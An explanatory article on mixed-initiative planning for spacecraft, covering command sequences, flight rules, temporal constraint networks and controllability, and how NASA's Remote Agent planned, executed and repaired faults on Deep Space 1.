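# Mixed-initiative planning in spacecraft operations, from Remote Agent to the Mars rovers

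## How spacecraft are commanded and who decides what

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer program both propose, change and check parts of one plan. A spacecraft's plan is a schedule of what it will do over the next hours or days, such as when it will turn its antenna to Earth, warm a motor, take a picture, drive, or switch off its computer so that the battery can charge. Operators traditionally wrote these schedules by hand and used software mainly to simulate the result and look for broken rules. In May 1999 NASA let a program plan and run a deep-space probe's activities, and its engineers have since put planning software into control rooms, on board an Earth satellite and on board a Mars rover. For each of these systems, someone had to settle which decisions people would keep.

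### Distance and contact

A radio signal needs between 6 and 44 minutes to reach Mars and return, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. That rules out steering by joystick, as Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, point out in their account of Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed in January 2004. (MER stands for Mars Exploration Rovers.)

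Limited contact restricts driving more than the delay does, since the delay alone would still allow slow, stop-and-go driving. Spirit and Opportunity could receive commands only when Earth was above the horizon, and their team preferred to send them after about 9:30 in the morning, local Mars time, once the solar panels were producing power. Sending data straight back to Earth used too much energy, so the rovers relayed it through two orbiters. Each orbiter passed overhead twice per sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes), for roughly fifteen minutes of contact each time. Two of the four passes came at night and drained the batteries, so the team rarely used them. The team usually sent commands once in the morning (the uplink) and received data once in the afternoon (the downlink).

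Contact can be even rarer for spacecraft farther out. Engineers designed Cassini, the Saturn probe NASA launched in 1997, to communicate with Earth for eight hours once a week outside its busiest periods, according to Pell, Sawyer and colleagues in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. Between scheduled contacts, a deep-space probe can transmit at a low rate, but there is no guarantee that an antenna on Earth will receive the signal, so the probe's designers cannot count on prompt help from the ground.

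Scheduled contacts also fail. In July 2023 a transmitter broke down at a station of the Deep Space Network, the radio dishes NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, so the Curiosity rover never received its plan for the weekend. The rover was working normally but had no instructions, a condition that Free (2023) calls "runout" in *Planning Take Two*.

### Writing a command sequence

People therefore have to decide in advance what the spacecraft will do. They traditionally use a command sequence, a list of commands, usually with fixed times, that the spacecraft carries out in order. Pell and colleagues describe how a team produces one. Scientists and managers first weigh competing observations against each other until they have a mission plan. Engineers then choose the commands to carry it out, which range from basic ones, such as opening a valve, to broad ones, such as turning the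 main antenna to Earth. They often run the sequence on a testbed, a ground copy of the spacecraft's computer, to predict how the spacecraft will respond, and they revise the sequence if they dislike the prediction. The Deep Space Network sends the finished list of dozens or hundreds of commands as a single unit, and an onboard program issues each command at its time. Afterward, specialists in power, heating, pointing and other areas compare the spacecraft's measurements of its own state with their predictions.

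On Mars the cycle repeats almost daily. During the main mission of Spirit and Opportunity, the ground team had 19.5 hours per sol to complete it, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues. MAPGEN is the ground tool the team used to plan each rover day. Five years on, Barrett and colleagues describe a 10-hour deadline, with up to three sols to plan in one shift. The shift opened with a meeting to choose the rover's activities. The team split up to write sequences in parallel, then met again to approve the schedule and the simulated motions of the wheels and arm, and once more to approve the individual sequences. Software merged the sequences and simulated the result to check for timing errors, and the team inspected the merged product once more before uplink. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that so much manual work can lead to human error, but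 they also credit it with catching errors and letting the team adapt to a dust storm or a Martian winter.

Much of the checking concerns flight rules, which are written limits on the commands operators may send. A typical rule forbids moving the robotic arm while the rover drives. Some rules exist because engineers found a flaw during development and launched without fully fixing it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Mars rovers, has a rule-checking program called FRESH. According to its documentation, each mission has hundreds to thousands of rules. Nearly all fit, at least in part, a few patterns: do not send command X in condition Y, do not send it with certain settings, or do not send it within a certain number of seconds of command Z. A computer can easily check whether X is among the day's commands, but Y is harder to check because it may depend on whether something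 unusual happened to the spacecraft that morning. The program therefore discards every rule that cannot apply and passes the rest, often about 20 to 50, to people.

Barrett and colleagues report that a team may formally waive a flight rule when analysis finds that it does not fit the circumstances, or when the spacecraft is already in danger and breaking the rule could get it out. They warn tool builders that software is much less useful if it treats every rule as absolute.

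### Fault protection and safe mode

Some failures need a response before the next contact. Fault protection is onboard software that detects dangerous conditions and puts the spacecraft in a safe state. It can sometimes repair the problem and resume. Otherwise it aborts the running sequence and puts the spacecraft in safe mode, which uses minimal hardware and can keep the spacecraft healthy for days or weeks while people work out what happened. The team loses the activities planned for that time.

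Cassini could not rely on safe mode when entering orbit around Saturn. It had to burn its main engine at the right moment, and going into safe mode then would have made it miss the planet. Its engineers wrote a special sequence for the burn. If the engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup engine, restart the sequence and recalculate the remaining change in speed. This took a lot of design effort and protected only one maneuver on one mission. Cassini had no general ability to write a new sequence after a failure. Pell and colleagues, who were building software with that ability, use Cassini to argue for it.

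Ordinary fault protection also responds so generally that one failure can make the spacecraft abandon a whole plan when parts of it could have safely continued, as Verma, Jónsson and colleagues (2005) observe in *Survey of Command Execution Systems for NASA Spacecraft and Robots*.

### What fixed times cost

A sequence with fixed times works well when operators can predict what the spacecraft will meet. They can forecast nearly everything that will change for a probe coasting between planets, because its motion follows celestial mechanics. Conditions are harder to predict for a rover driving on sand in fluctuating cold. Parjan and Gaines (2024) write in *In OBP We Trust* that predicting resource use has been a problem for every Mars rover mission so far.

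Planners on Earth can't know exactly how long each activity will take. If a drive might take 60 minutes or 90, and the next activity has a fixed start, they must allow 90. The general practice, according to Verma and colleagues, is to assume that each activity takes the longest it possibly can. Planners must also estimate how long to heat motors and instruments before use, which depends on how cold they are.

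Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, describe a simple sol for Perseverance, the Mars 2020 rover, with a drive followed by science observations. Operators on the ground reserve time for heating plus a margin, then the drive plus another margin, then the science. By this estimate, the rover has no resources left for an extra observation, so it has to be dropped. On Mars, the heating and the drive both finish early. With fixed start times, the next activity still begins as scheduled, and the computer stays on and uses energy until then.

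In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Gaines, Doran and colleagues at JPL compared plans for Curiosity, which has worked on Mars since 2012, with what the rover did during three periods of its mission. They found that the operations team allowed margin for activities and also reserved "cleanup" time for shutting down any that overran it.

| Campaign | Length | Additional work the rover could have done |
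|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 sols | 72 hours |
| Artist's Drive | 24 sols | 62 hours |
| Marias Pass | 24 sols | 70 hours |

That comes to two and a half to four hours per sol, estimated from unused energy and time the rover spent awake without doing useful work. The researchers did the study as groundwork for software they hoped to build, and they left out Curiosity's rock-drilling campaigns. Margin explains only part of the loss. Gaines and colleagues judged that perhaps the largest factor was the need for people to look at fresh data before choosing targets and routes, especially when the rover's afternoon data reached Earth too late for that day's planning shift. Better timing on board would not recover the hours lost while waiting for people to review the data.

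### Planner and executive

Two kinds of software can take over parts of this work. A planner chooses activities and schedules them to reach a set of goals without breaking any limit. An executive carries out a plan by issuing the commands, monitoring what happens and reacting when events differ from the plan.

Somebody planning a Saturday morning of errands checks the opening hours and writes a list: the library first because it closes at noon, the post office on the way back, and frozen food last so that it does not thaw. Going out and doing the errands is execution, which takes different skills. If the line at the post office is long, the shopper decides whether to wait or come back later. If the library is closed for repairs, the list itself may need redoing, and the shopper phones home.

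In traditional operations, people do all the planning, and the onboard executive consists only of fault protection and a program that steps through the sequence. Verma and colleagues note that these sequences typically contain no conditions or loops. Software that assigns times to activities but does not choose them is a scheduler, though engineers often call schedulers "planners" too.

A more capable executive or planner can also accept goals, which specify a result without the steps for reaching it. In *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues compare a goal with a traditional sequence for turning a spacecraft. The sequence might switch thruster A on at 12 hours, 5 minutes and 27.2 seconds on day 13, and off again 2.3 seconds later. The equivalent goal would be that the spacecraft points in a certain direction for as long as camera 1 is photographing a certain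 target. If the spacecraft has drifted since the team wrote the goal, the software can fire the thrusters for longer, and if the spacecraft already points the right way, the software need not fire them. The timed sequence is correct only if the spacecraft starts in the orientation the ground team expected.

That freedom also made mission managers nervous. Freed and colleagues, who advocated such software, reported that most managers refused to fly it because its decisions are hard to understand and inspect, and therefore hard to evaluate before launch.

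### Sharing one plan

One response is to let software do part of the planning while making sure people can still understand and change the result. Bresina and colleagues trace the idea to a 1996 paper by Burstein and McDermott, who saw its purpose as collaboration between a person and an automated system on a high-quality plan. For the rovers, the builders of MAPGEN rejected full automation, in which the operator loads the goals, pushes a button and waits. The person who presented the plan at the approval meeting had to be able to explain and defend it, and nobody could write down for the software everything that made one plan better than another, such as which cuts would hurt the scientists least.

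*Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* (Allen and Ferguson, 2002) describes a prototype in which a person and a program planned the evacuation of a fictional island before a hurricane. The person could propose a helicopter, change its starting point, ask how long the trip would take, undo a step, or compare the plan with one that used buses. Allen and Ferguson concluded that the software must let people work on a small piece at a time, in any order, and must keep the plan stable. If the program computes a new optimum after every remark, it may rearrange everything, and the person then loses track of the plan even though it has improved by the program's measure.

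People and software can work on the same plan at different times. For Perseverance, people on Earth choose the activities and their limits, and software on the rover sets the activity times hours later. The people therefore cannot see the plan's final form before it runs.

### Four points of authority

Authority over a spacecraft's plan means the power to set its goals and limits, edit it, approve it before uplink, or stop it while it runs. People can keep all four powers or delegate some of them.

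Before any plan exists, people set the goals and limits, such as which rock to photograph, how much energy the day may use, and which flight rules apply. They keep this control even when software does everything afterward, though that control then depends on whether they expressed what they wanted. Pell and colleagues found that operators also wanted to limit the planning itself, with policies for when onboard software could make a new plan and when it had to wait for the ground.

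Editing a draft means moving, shortening, adding or deleting activities. Editors control every command in a handwritten sequence, but planning software can make further changes in response to an edit. Moving one observation may cause the software to move three others, for example, and the editor keeps control only by seeing and understanding those changes.

Approval is the team's final review before uplink. For a timed sequence, the team approves the exact commands the spacecraft will issue, barring a fault. When an onboard planner will set the times, no final schedule exists yet, so the team approves the activities, the limits and a prediction of what the spacecraft will do. The rest of the team's confidence has to come from software tests.

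Distance matters most when operators need to stop a running plan. Most spacecraft can accept a command at once, but a rover with one uplink per sol may finish its plan before anyone on Earth knows that something went wrong. Operators therefore largely decide in advance when a plan should stop, through fault protection and conditions they write into the plan. Operators asked Remote Agent's designers for a way to force the spacecraft into a stable, predictable state, but Pell and colleagues cautioned that this interrupts everything on board and may lose important activities. Sending the software a correction, for instance that a sensor is faulty, is less disruptive but gives the operator less control.

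NASA has divided these powers differently on each of the following missions:

- May 1999: Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Remote Agent, a package of planning, execution and diagnosis software, controlled it in a short flight experiment.
- From 2004: Earth Observing One, an Earth satellite. Onboard software planned its observations, and managers admitted that software only after the satellite had completed its original mission.
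- From January 2004: Spirit and Opportunity. Operators planned each rover day on the ground with MAPGEN, for about six years on Spirit and fourteen on Opportunity.
- 2008 and 2012: the Phoenix lander and the Curiosity rover reached Mars, and their teams worked with newer ground planning tools.
- From 2021: Perseverance. Its Onboard Planner, which schedules activities on the rover itself, entered use on October 5, 2023.

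## Plans with flexible times

A flexible plan gives each activity a range of allowed start and end times instead of one fixed time. Remote Agent's planner produced flexible plans for the executive on board Deep Space 1. MAPGEN showed rover operators a schedule on their screens and kept a flexible plan in the background, which it used to work out how far an activity could move. The two programs use the same mathematics because MAPGEN's reasoning engine, EUROPA, was developed from Remote Agent's planner.

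### Timelines, tokens and compatibilities

Both programs describe a spacecraft as a set of timelines, one for each part that can be in only one state at a time. A rover's wheels might have a timeline with the states "parked" and "driving", and a camera might have one with "off", "warming up", "ready" and "taking a picture". A token is an activity or state over an interval, such as one drive or one period with the camera off. Tokens on the same timeline cannot overlap, so no plan can have the rover parked and driving at once.

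A compatibility is a rule that specifies which other tokens a given token needs and how their times must relate. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues (2003), in *MAPGEN Planner*, use the example of a picture, which requires that the camera be on and warmed up beforehand and that nothing else use it meanwhile. A planner that adds a picture must therefore also add a warm-up, unless the plan already has one. The warm-up may need further tokens, so a few goals can grow into a full plan. Compatibilities can also express flight rules. To forbid arm movements during a drive, an engineer can write a compatibility that puts every drive inside a token for "arm stowed".

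### Simple temporal networks

Compatibilities limit when things can happen, and the planner has to check that all the limits can hold together. The method comes from Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, who had no spacecraft in mind and illustrated it with two men commuting to work. Their basic unit is the time point, a moment such as the start or end of a token. A simple temporal network is a set of time points joined by constraints of the form

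a ≤ y − x ≤ b

where x and y are time points and a and b are numbers. If the numbers are minutes, y must come at least a minutes and at most b minutes after x. Either limit can be missing.

Clock times can be expressed the same way if one time point serves as the origin. Ai-Chang and colleagues describe a picture that must start between 10:10 and 10:30. With the origin at 10:00, the constraint in minutes is 10 ≤ picture − origin ≤ 30. If a MAPGEN user tried to drag this picture past 10:30, it would stop there. The older editing tool that MAPGEN extended would have let the user put it anywhere and reported the violation afterward.

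Suppose a rover has to drive and then take an image, starting no earlier than 10:00 (minute 0) and finishing by noon (minute 120). The drive takes 60 to 90 minutes and the image takes 15. The constraints are:

- drive start − origin ≥ 0
- 60 ≤ drive end − drive start ≤ 90
- image start − drive end ≥ 0
- image end − image start = 15
- image end − origin ≤ 120

The deadline applies only to the end of the image, but it also restricts everything before it. The image must start by minute 105 to finish by 120, so the drive must end by 105. Even the shortest drive takes 60 minutes, so it must start by minute 45. Working forward from minute 0 gives the earliest times. This process is propagation, and it produces a window for every time point:

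| Time point | Earliest minute | Latest minute |
|---|---|---|
| Drive starts | 0 | 45 |
| Drive ends | 60 | 105 |
| Image starts | 60 | 105 |
| Image ends | 75 | 120 |

Dechter and colleagues proved that every time in such a window belongs to at least one schedule that meets all the constraints. But the windows depend on each other. A drive that starts at minute 45 and ends at minute 60 fits both windows but lasts only 15 minutes. After choosing one time, the planner has to propagate the constraints again before choosing the next.

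### Shortest paths and negative cycles

A computer does this by turning the network into a distance graph. It splits each constraint into two upper limits. The limit y − x ≤ b becomes an arrow from x to y with length b, and the limit x − y ≤ −a becomes an arrow from y back to x with length −a. The drive gets a forward arrow of length 90 and a backward arrow of length −60.

Adding the lengths along any path of arrows gives a limit on how much later the last time point can be than the first, and the shortest path gives the tightest limit. The latest start of the drive is therefore the length of the shortest path from the origin to that point. This path runs from the origin to the end of the image (120), back to the image's start (−15), back to the end of the drive (0) and back to the drive's start (−60), for a total of 45. The earliest time for each point is the length of the shortest path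 from that point to the origin, with the sign reversed.

Now suppose the route crosses soft sand, and the team expects the drive to take between 110 and 140 minutes. The same path then has a length of 120 − 15 − 110 = −5. The constraint that the drive cannot start before minute 0 is an arrow of length 0 from the drive's start to the origin, which closes the loop. The loop's lengths add up to less than zero, which makes it a negative cycle. Together, its constraints require the origin to come at least five minutes before itself, which is impossible. The drive and the 15-minute image need at least 125 minutes, and only 120 are available.

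A plan is consistent, meaning that at least one schedule satisfies it, exactly when its distance graph has no negative cycle. Dechter and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work on inequalities. The sand example shows why a negative cycle makes a plan impossible. Without a negative cycle, going around a loop never shortens a path, so each time point has a definite shortest distance from the origin. Setting every time point to that distance gives a valid schedule, because the distance to y can't exceed the distance to x plus the length of the arrow from x to y, which is the constraint the arrow represents. In the original example, this schedule puts everything as late as possible, starting the drive at minute 45 and finishing the image at minute 120.

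The check is also fast. The standard Floyd-Warshall algorithm computes the shortest distance between every pair of time points, and any negative cycle shows up as a negative distance from a time point to itself. Doubling the number of time points makes the computation take about eight times as long, which is slow enough growth for a planner to repeat the check as it builds a plan. The constraints in a negative cycle are the ones that conflict. In the sand example, the team could extend the deadline by five minutes, shorten the image to ten minutes, or choose a shorter drive.

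### Dispatching

An executive that receives a flexible plan chooses the actual times as it carries out the plan, which is known as dispatching. It starts an activity once the activity's window is open and everything that must come before it has happened, then records the time and updates the remaining windows. Assume for now that the executive can choose how long the drive lasts, for example by setting the speed. If it starts the drive at minute 20, the window for the end of the drive shrinks from 60–105 to 80–105. A 90-minute drive would end at minute 110, too late for the image, so the executive must keep the drive to 85 minutes or less.

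Dispatching can go wrong even when the plan is consistent. *Reformulating Temporal Plans For Efficient Execution* (Muscettola, Morris and Tsamardinos, 1998) shows this with a plan of two tasks, one lasting one minute and the other two. Both must start within ten minutes of the plan's beginning, and they must end at the same moment. Propagation gives a start window of 1 to 10 for the short task and 0 to 9 for the long one. If neither has started at minute 5, both windows are open, so the executive may start the short task. It will then end at minute 6, so the long task should have started at minute 4.

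The executive could avoid this mistake by updating the whole plan before every decision, but the computing time would delay its commands. Muscettola and colleagues wanted it to update only the time points directly connected to the one that had just happened. To allow this, a program prepares the plan in advance by computing the shortest distances between all pairs of time points and adding them as explicit constraints. One of these constraints requires the long task to start one minute before the short one, which the original plan only implied. They proved that an executive making only local updates will always execute this expanded plan correctly, a property they named dispatchability.

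The expanded plan has far more constraints than the executive needs, so the program then deletes every constraint that another one always makes redundant. The two-task plan shrinks to a chain in which the long task starts 0 to 9 minutes after the beginning, the short task starts one minute later, and both end one minute after that. Muscettola and colleagues wrote the program for Remote Agent and tested it on the three plans they expected Deep Space 1 to fly. The reduced plans had 5% to 7% as many constraints as the fully expanded versions, and 40% to 70% as many as the originals.

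### When Mars determines the duration

An executive can't choose how long a drive takes, because that depends on the ground and on how much the wheels slip. Suppose it starts the drive at minute 30, within the window of 0 to 45. If the drive takes 80 minutes, the rover arrives at minute 110 and finishes the image at minute 125, five minutes after the deadline, even though the plan was consistent and the executive followed it. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the drive has to start early enough to allow for the longest possible drive, which is 90 minutes. The latest safe start is therefore minute 120 − 15 − 90 = 15, which is 30 minutes earlier than the consistency check allows.

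A plan is controllable if the executive can meet every constraint no matter how long the uncertain activities take, within their stated limits. Researchers distinguish three versions of controllability, which are more or less demanding depending on what the executive knows when it makes each choice.

If a plan is strongly controllable, the executive can fix all its own times in advance. The example qualifies because the drive can start at minute 15 and the image at minute 105. Operators do the same when they write a command sequence with enough margin for the longest drive. If the drive takes only 60 minutes, the rover arrives at minute 75 and waits half an hour.

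Dynamic controllability lets the executive react to what has already happened. Suppose scientists also want the image to start within ten minutes of the drive ending. No fixed start time will work, because the drive could end at any point in a 30-minute range, but an executive that starts the image as soon as the drive ends will succeed.

Weak controllability requires only that a valid schedule exist for each possible duration. For example, a heater might have to come on 15 to 20 minutes before the drive ends. This is easy to schedule if the drive's length is known in advance, but the executive can measure it only when the drive ends, which is too late to turn the heater on.

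Dynamic controllability is the most useful of the three for a spacecraft, and it was the hardest to check. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) found, to their surprise, that a computer can check it efficiently. But their method's running time depended partly on the size of the durations, so a plan with long activities could take many more steps. *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited*, a paper from 2005, removed that dependence. Its method sets every uncertain duration to its maximum, looks for a negative cycle, and works out new constraints that the uncertainty implies. In the drive example, it replaces the length of −60 on the backward arrow with −90, and the shortest path to the drive's start becomes 15. The method then adds this limit to the plan as an ordinary constraint.

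The shortest duration can matter as well. Suppose the image must start within ten minutes of the end of the drive, and the light is too poor before minute 75. A drive that starts at minute 0 could end at minute 60, and the image would then have to start by minute 70, in bad light. The drive can therefore safely start only between minutes 5 and 15.

Some plans also require the executive to follow a conditional instruction called a "wait", as Hunsberger and Posenato explain in *A Better Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal Dispatchable Form*. (An STNU is a simple temporal network with uncertain durations.) For example, if a heater may come on no more than five minutes before the drive ends, the executive must keep it off until the drive ends or has lasted 85 minutes, whichever comes first. After 85 minutes, even the longest drive has only five minutes left.

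Remote Agent's builders knew about the problem. Muscettola, Morris and colleagues (1998) discuss the difference between controllable and uncontrollable events as an issue in connecting the planner to the executive. But the 2005 paper reports that its researchers knew of no deployed system that fully handled uncertain durations. By then, six years had passed since Remote Agent's flight, and MAPGEN had been in daily use for more than a year.

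### What the plan leaves open

A flexible plan represents every schedule that its constraints allow, so anyone who approves it approves all of them. In the example, the image could start at 11:00 or 11:45. If the shadows at 11:45 would spoil it, someone has to add a constraint that rules out that time, because the executive treats all times in the window as equally good. The network also doesn't represent energy. A start time within the limits could still drain the battery, so planning software needs a separate model of power.

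The software or its users must also choose the order of activities. A simple temporal network can require the drive to come before the arm work, but it can't require only that the two not overlap. *Simple Temporal Networks* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2021) describes an extended type of network that can, though it needs considerably more computation. Each either-or choice doubles the number of possible plans, so 20 choices give more than a million. Planners use shortcuts to avoid trying them all. Remote Agent's planner searched through such choices on its own, while MAPGEN's users could make some of them by hand.

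The stated durations are also a human judgment. The controllability check covers only durations within the limits. It can be overcautious because it covers every combination of them, including some that may never occur. If the rover is still driving after 90 minutes, the plan no longer guarantees that the image will finish on time. Engineers have to decide beforehand whether the executive should then stop the drive, skip the image or request a new plan.

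## How Remote Agent turned goals into commands

Remote Agent had only two goals in the flight experiment of May 1999. Controllers wanted an hour of orbit determination (working out the probe's position and path) every day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine, a weak electric engine that ran on solar power. *Remote Agent Experiment*, the validation report by the software's builders, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes how the software worked out the rest, including which asteroids to photograph and when to turn the spacecraft.

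Four programs divided the work:

| Program | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | The stored list of mission goals | The goals for the next few days |
| Planner/Scheduler | Those goals and the spacecraft's expected state | A flexible plan |
| Smart Executive | The plan | Individual commands |
| Livingstone | The commands and the sensor readings | The state of each component, and repairs for failures |

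Remote Agent sent its commands to Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software, which still handled details such as firing thrusters to keep the spacecraft pointed in a given direction. Remote Agent controlled only part of the spacecraft: the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control (the system that points the spacecraft) and some power switches.

### From an hour of navigation to a snapshot

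The Mission Manager kept the goals in a file called the mission profile, which could in principle cover a whole mission. It passed the planner only the goals for the next planning period, or horizon, which typically lasted several days. It also passed the spacecraft state that the executive predicted for the start of the new plan. Operators could edit the profile by radio, for instance when the schedule of ground stations changed.

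If the next horizon includes an hour of orbit determination, a rule in the planner's model requires pictures of "beacon" asteroids, whose known orbits make them useful landmarks. The model does not list suitable asteroids, so the planner gets a set of targets from AutoNav, the probe's navigation software. The builders called such outside programs planning experts. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) considered it unrealistic to put every subject into the planner's model when other teams had often already written specialized software.

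For each asteroid, the planner adds a token to the camera's timeline for taking a series of images. In the version Muscettola and colleagues published before launch, the token requires that the camera be working and ready, that 140 watts be available, and that the spacecraft point steadily at the target the whole time.

The spacecraft normally keeps its main antenna pointed at Earth unless a goal requires another direction. The planner therefore has to add a turn from Earth to the asteroid. The turn's duration depends on where it starts and ends, so the planner cannot set it until it has placed the turn between two pointings. It then queries the attitude control software, which returns the duration and whether the turn is allowed. For the experiment, the model allowed only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun.

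An hour might be too short to photograph every asteroid AutoNav requested. The planner could drop low-priority pictures that did not fit, and the team included this case in its test scenarios.

The finished plan contains a task such as "take navigation images". The executive breaks this task into commands for individual snapshots and sends them one at a time, while checking that the camera stays on.

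### The rule for thrusting

The planner handled the engine goal with the same kind of rule, a compatibility. Bernard and colleagues give the one for thrusting, which sets four conditions:

- The spacecraft points in a constant direction for the whole period of thrust.
- Thrusting uses 2,416 watts from start to finish.
- The engine is in standby immediately before.
- The engine returns to standby immediately afterward.

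The time conditions go into the plan's temporal network. If the spacecraft holds its direction from time p₁ to p₂ and thrusts from t₁ to t₂, the first condition becomes t₁ − p₁ ≥ 0 and p₂ − t₂ ≥ 0. The spacecraft can start holding its direction before the thrust begins and keep holding it after the thrust ends, but it cannot turn while thrusting.

The planner represented constant pointing as a token, although it may look like inactivity. Muscettola and colleagues explain that the thrusters can fire more often while holding a very precise direction than during a turn, when they may need to fire only at the beginning and end. The planner therefore made no distinction between actions and states, since both took time, could use power, and could require other things to happen around them.

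The planner added up the predicted peak power use of the planned activities and kept the total below the solar panels' expected supply, which the operations team forecast and put in the mission profile. Thrusting and taking a picture together would need 2,556 watts, but a separate rule already forbade doing both at once. The planner therefore had to stop the engine for navigation pictures and keep count of the thrust accumulated before and after.

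The planner treated every rule in its model as absolute, whereas a human team can waive a flight rule. If engineers had encoded a limit too cautiously, it stayed in force until someone changed the model or the goals.

### Searching for a plan

The planner starts with an incomplete plan that holds only the goals and the spacecraft's initial state. It looks for something missing, such as the pointing needed to take an image, and chooses a way to supply it. Each choice adds constraints, which the planner propagates through the network. It repeats this until nothing is missing.

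When the planner's choices conflict, it undoes the most recent one and tries the next option. This method, called chronological backtracking, works well if the latest choice caused the conflict, but it can waste a lot of time if the mistake came earlier. Suppose the planner schedules the engine's start-up too late, then makes three more choices with four options each. It may try all 64 combinations of the later choices before it returns to the start-up time, a problem engineers call thrashing.

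To reduce the planner's search, Remote Agent's builders wrote heuristics, rules of thumb that assign a numeric priority to each gap in the plan and so influence which gap the planner works on first. They had to tune these for the spacecraft. Another mission could reuse the search program unchanged but would have to change the model and the heuristics.

The resulting plans were fairly small, each with 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out, 50 to 80 tokens in all, and 90 to 134 constraints. One of the activities was making the next plan, so the planner could work on that while the executive carried out the current one.

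### Carrying out the plan

Besides setting the exact times, the executive chose how to do each task, using procedures that programmers had written with alternatives for different circumstances. The thrusting procedure first checked the engine's state. If the engine was in standby, the executive set the thrust level and waited for confirmation before switching attitude control to thrusting mode. If the engine was already running, the executive only changed the level. In any other state, the procedure failed.

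A timed sequence sends a command and moves on, but the executive also had to maintain the result. In *Remote Agent Demonstration*, Dorais, Kurien and Rajan give the example of keeping a device on for a set period. If the device switches itself off during that period, the executive issues whatever commands will turn it back on.

Remote Agent's executive used locks to maintain the conditions that tasks needed. For example, a task that needed the camera on locked the camera's power switch in the "on" state in the executive's database. If the recorded state changed, the executive interrupted every task that depended on that lock and tried to restore the state. If it could not do so before a hard deadline, it abandoned the plan.

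### Working out what had failed

The executive depended on Livingstone to determine the spacecraft's state, since a sensor reading alone can be misleading. Livingstone modeled each component as having a few possible modes. A power switch could be on, off, tripped on, tripped off, stuck on, stuck off, or in an unknown state. Each switch also had a position sensor, which had four modes because it could fail too.

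If the executive commands the camera's switch to turn on, Livingstone predicts that the position sensor will read "on" and that current will flow. If current flows but the sensor reads "off", a failed position sensor alone would explain both readings. A failed switch is less likely, because the current reading would also have to be wrong. If there is no current either, a failed switch becomes the simpler explanation.

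The model had 12 switches and 12 position sensors, which alone have more than 200 quadrillion combinations of modes. Livingstone searched from the most likely combination downward and used each contradiction it found to rule out others, so it did not have to check them all.

The model also used rough categories instead of exact quantities, such as "not zero" for a current of 0.3 amps. Bernard and colleagues argue that such models are easier to write and check, and that small errors in the numbers do not affect them. The models can also support a useful repair when the diagnosis is incomplete. In one of the team's test faults, Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but not which one, so it recommended a different attitude control mode that would work in both cases.

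Every component also had an "unknown" mode for behavior that fit no other mode, so Livingstone could detect failures that nobody had foreseen.

### Repairing a fault within the plan

Remote Agent tried to repair a fault without changing the plan. If the camera failed to turn on for the navigation images, the local repair loop would run as follows:

1. The executive sends the command to turn on the camera, and Livingstone predicts the sensor readings that should follow.
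2. The readings do not match, so Livingstone searches for the most likely failure and reports the new state to the executive.
3. The executive requests a repair.
4. Livingstone finds the cheapest state that would meet the need and that the spacecraft can reach from its current condition. It returns the first action toward that state, such as sending the command again, resetting a device or switching to backup equipment.
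5. The executive carries out the action, and Livingstone checks the readings again. They repeat this until the camera is on or no repairs remain.
6. If the repair succeeds, the imaging task continues.

The planner is not involved in the repair, and the task never counts as failed. This works only if the plan allows enough extra time for the repair, which is one use of flexible durations.

A repair can also disrupt other parts of a spacecraft. On Deep Space 1, the motors that swiveled the engine and those that turned the solar panels shared an electronics board. Restarting the board could restore contact with the engine's motors, but the spacecraft would temporarily lose control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues therefore wanted repairs to take account of everything else the spacecraft was doing.

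### Abandoning the plan

If no repair worked, Remote Agent used a second loop:

1. Livingstone concludes that the camera is unusable.
2. The executive ends the imaging task as a failure and discards the rest of the plan, because later tasks may also have assumed a working camera.
3. The executive puts the spacecraft in a stable standby state. The ordinary flight software does not treat this as a fault.
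4. The executive sends the planner the current state of the spacecraft, including the failed device. The Mission Manager supplies the goals.
5. The planner makes a new plan that meets the goals as far as it can without the camera.
6. The executive leaves standby and starts the new plan.

The builders designed a simulated fault to test this loop. They fed Remote Agent false readings indicating that the camera's power switch was stuck on when the plan required the camera to be off. After several failed attempts to turn the camera off, the software was supposed to classify the switch as permanently stuck and make a new plan that left the camera on.

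Like ordinary fault protection, this loop can cancel activities that could have continued safely, but it can also write a replacement plan without waiting for people on Earth.

### What it cost to run

Deep Space 1 had a 20 MHz processor and 128 MB of memory, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. The project let Remote Agent use up to 45% of the processor and 32 MB of memory. It used 20% of the processor with only the executive and Livingstone running, and 45% while the planner was working. Bernard and colleagues list its memory use as 32 MB at peak and 20 MB on average, though they measured a peak of about 29 MB in testing. To make the software fit, they had to remove unneeded development tools from Lisp, the programming language they used.

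The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to make each plan. This did little harm during normal operation, because the previous plan kept running, but after a serious fault the spacecraft had to wait in standby for the new plan. That wait was much shorter than the days it can take people to recover a spacecraft from safe mode, but Bernard and colleagues judged the planner unsuitable for situations that needed a response within seconds or a few minutes. They considered the executive and Livingstone the best candidates for onboard use in critical phases, such as entering orbit.

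### Comparison with ordinary fault protection

Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent's behavior was "not qualitatively different" from that of conventional fault protection or attitude control. Attitude control fires thrusters at times no operator chose, and fault protection reconfigures equipment without permission from Earth. In both cases, engineers can predict the range of possible behavior but not each action, and they gain confidence through testing. The builders thought the same approach would work for Remote Agent.

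The comparison with conventional fault protection is reasonable for the executive, whose procedures people had written in advance, and for simple repairs such as resetting a device. It fits the planner less well, because engineers write conventional fault responses one by one and can test each of them, while the planner composes a sequence from the goals, the spacecraft's state and the results it gets from other programs. Muscettola and colleagues argued for software that could reason on board partly because people could not prepare every response in advance. For the same reason, people could not review every response in advance.

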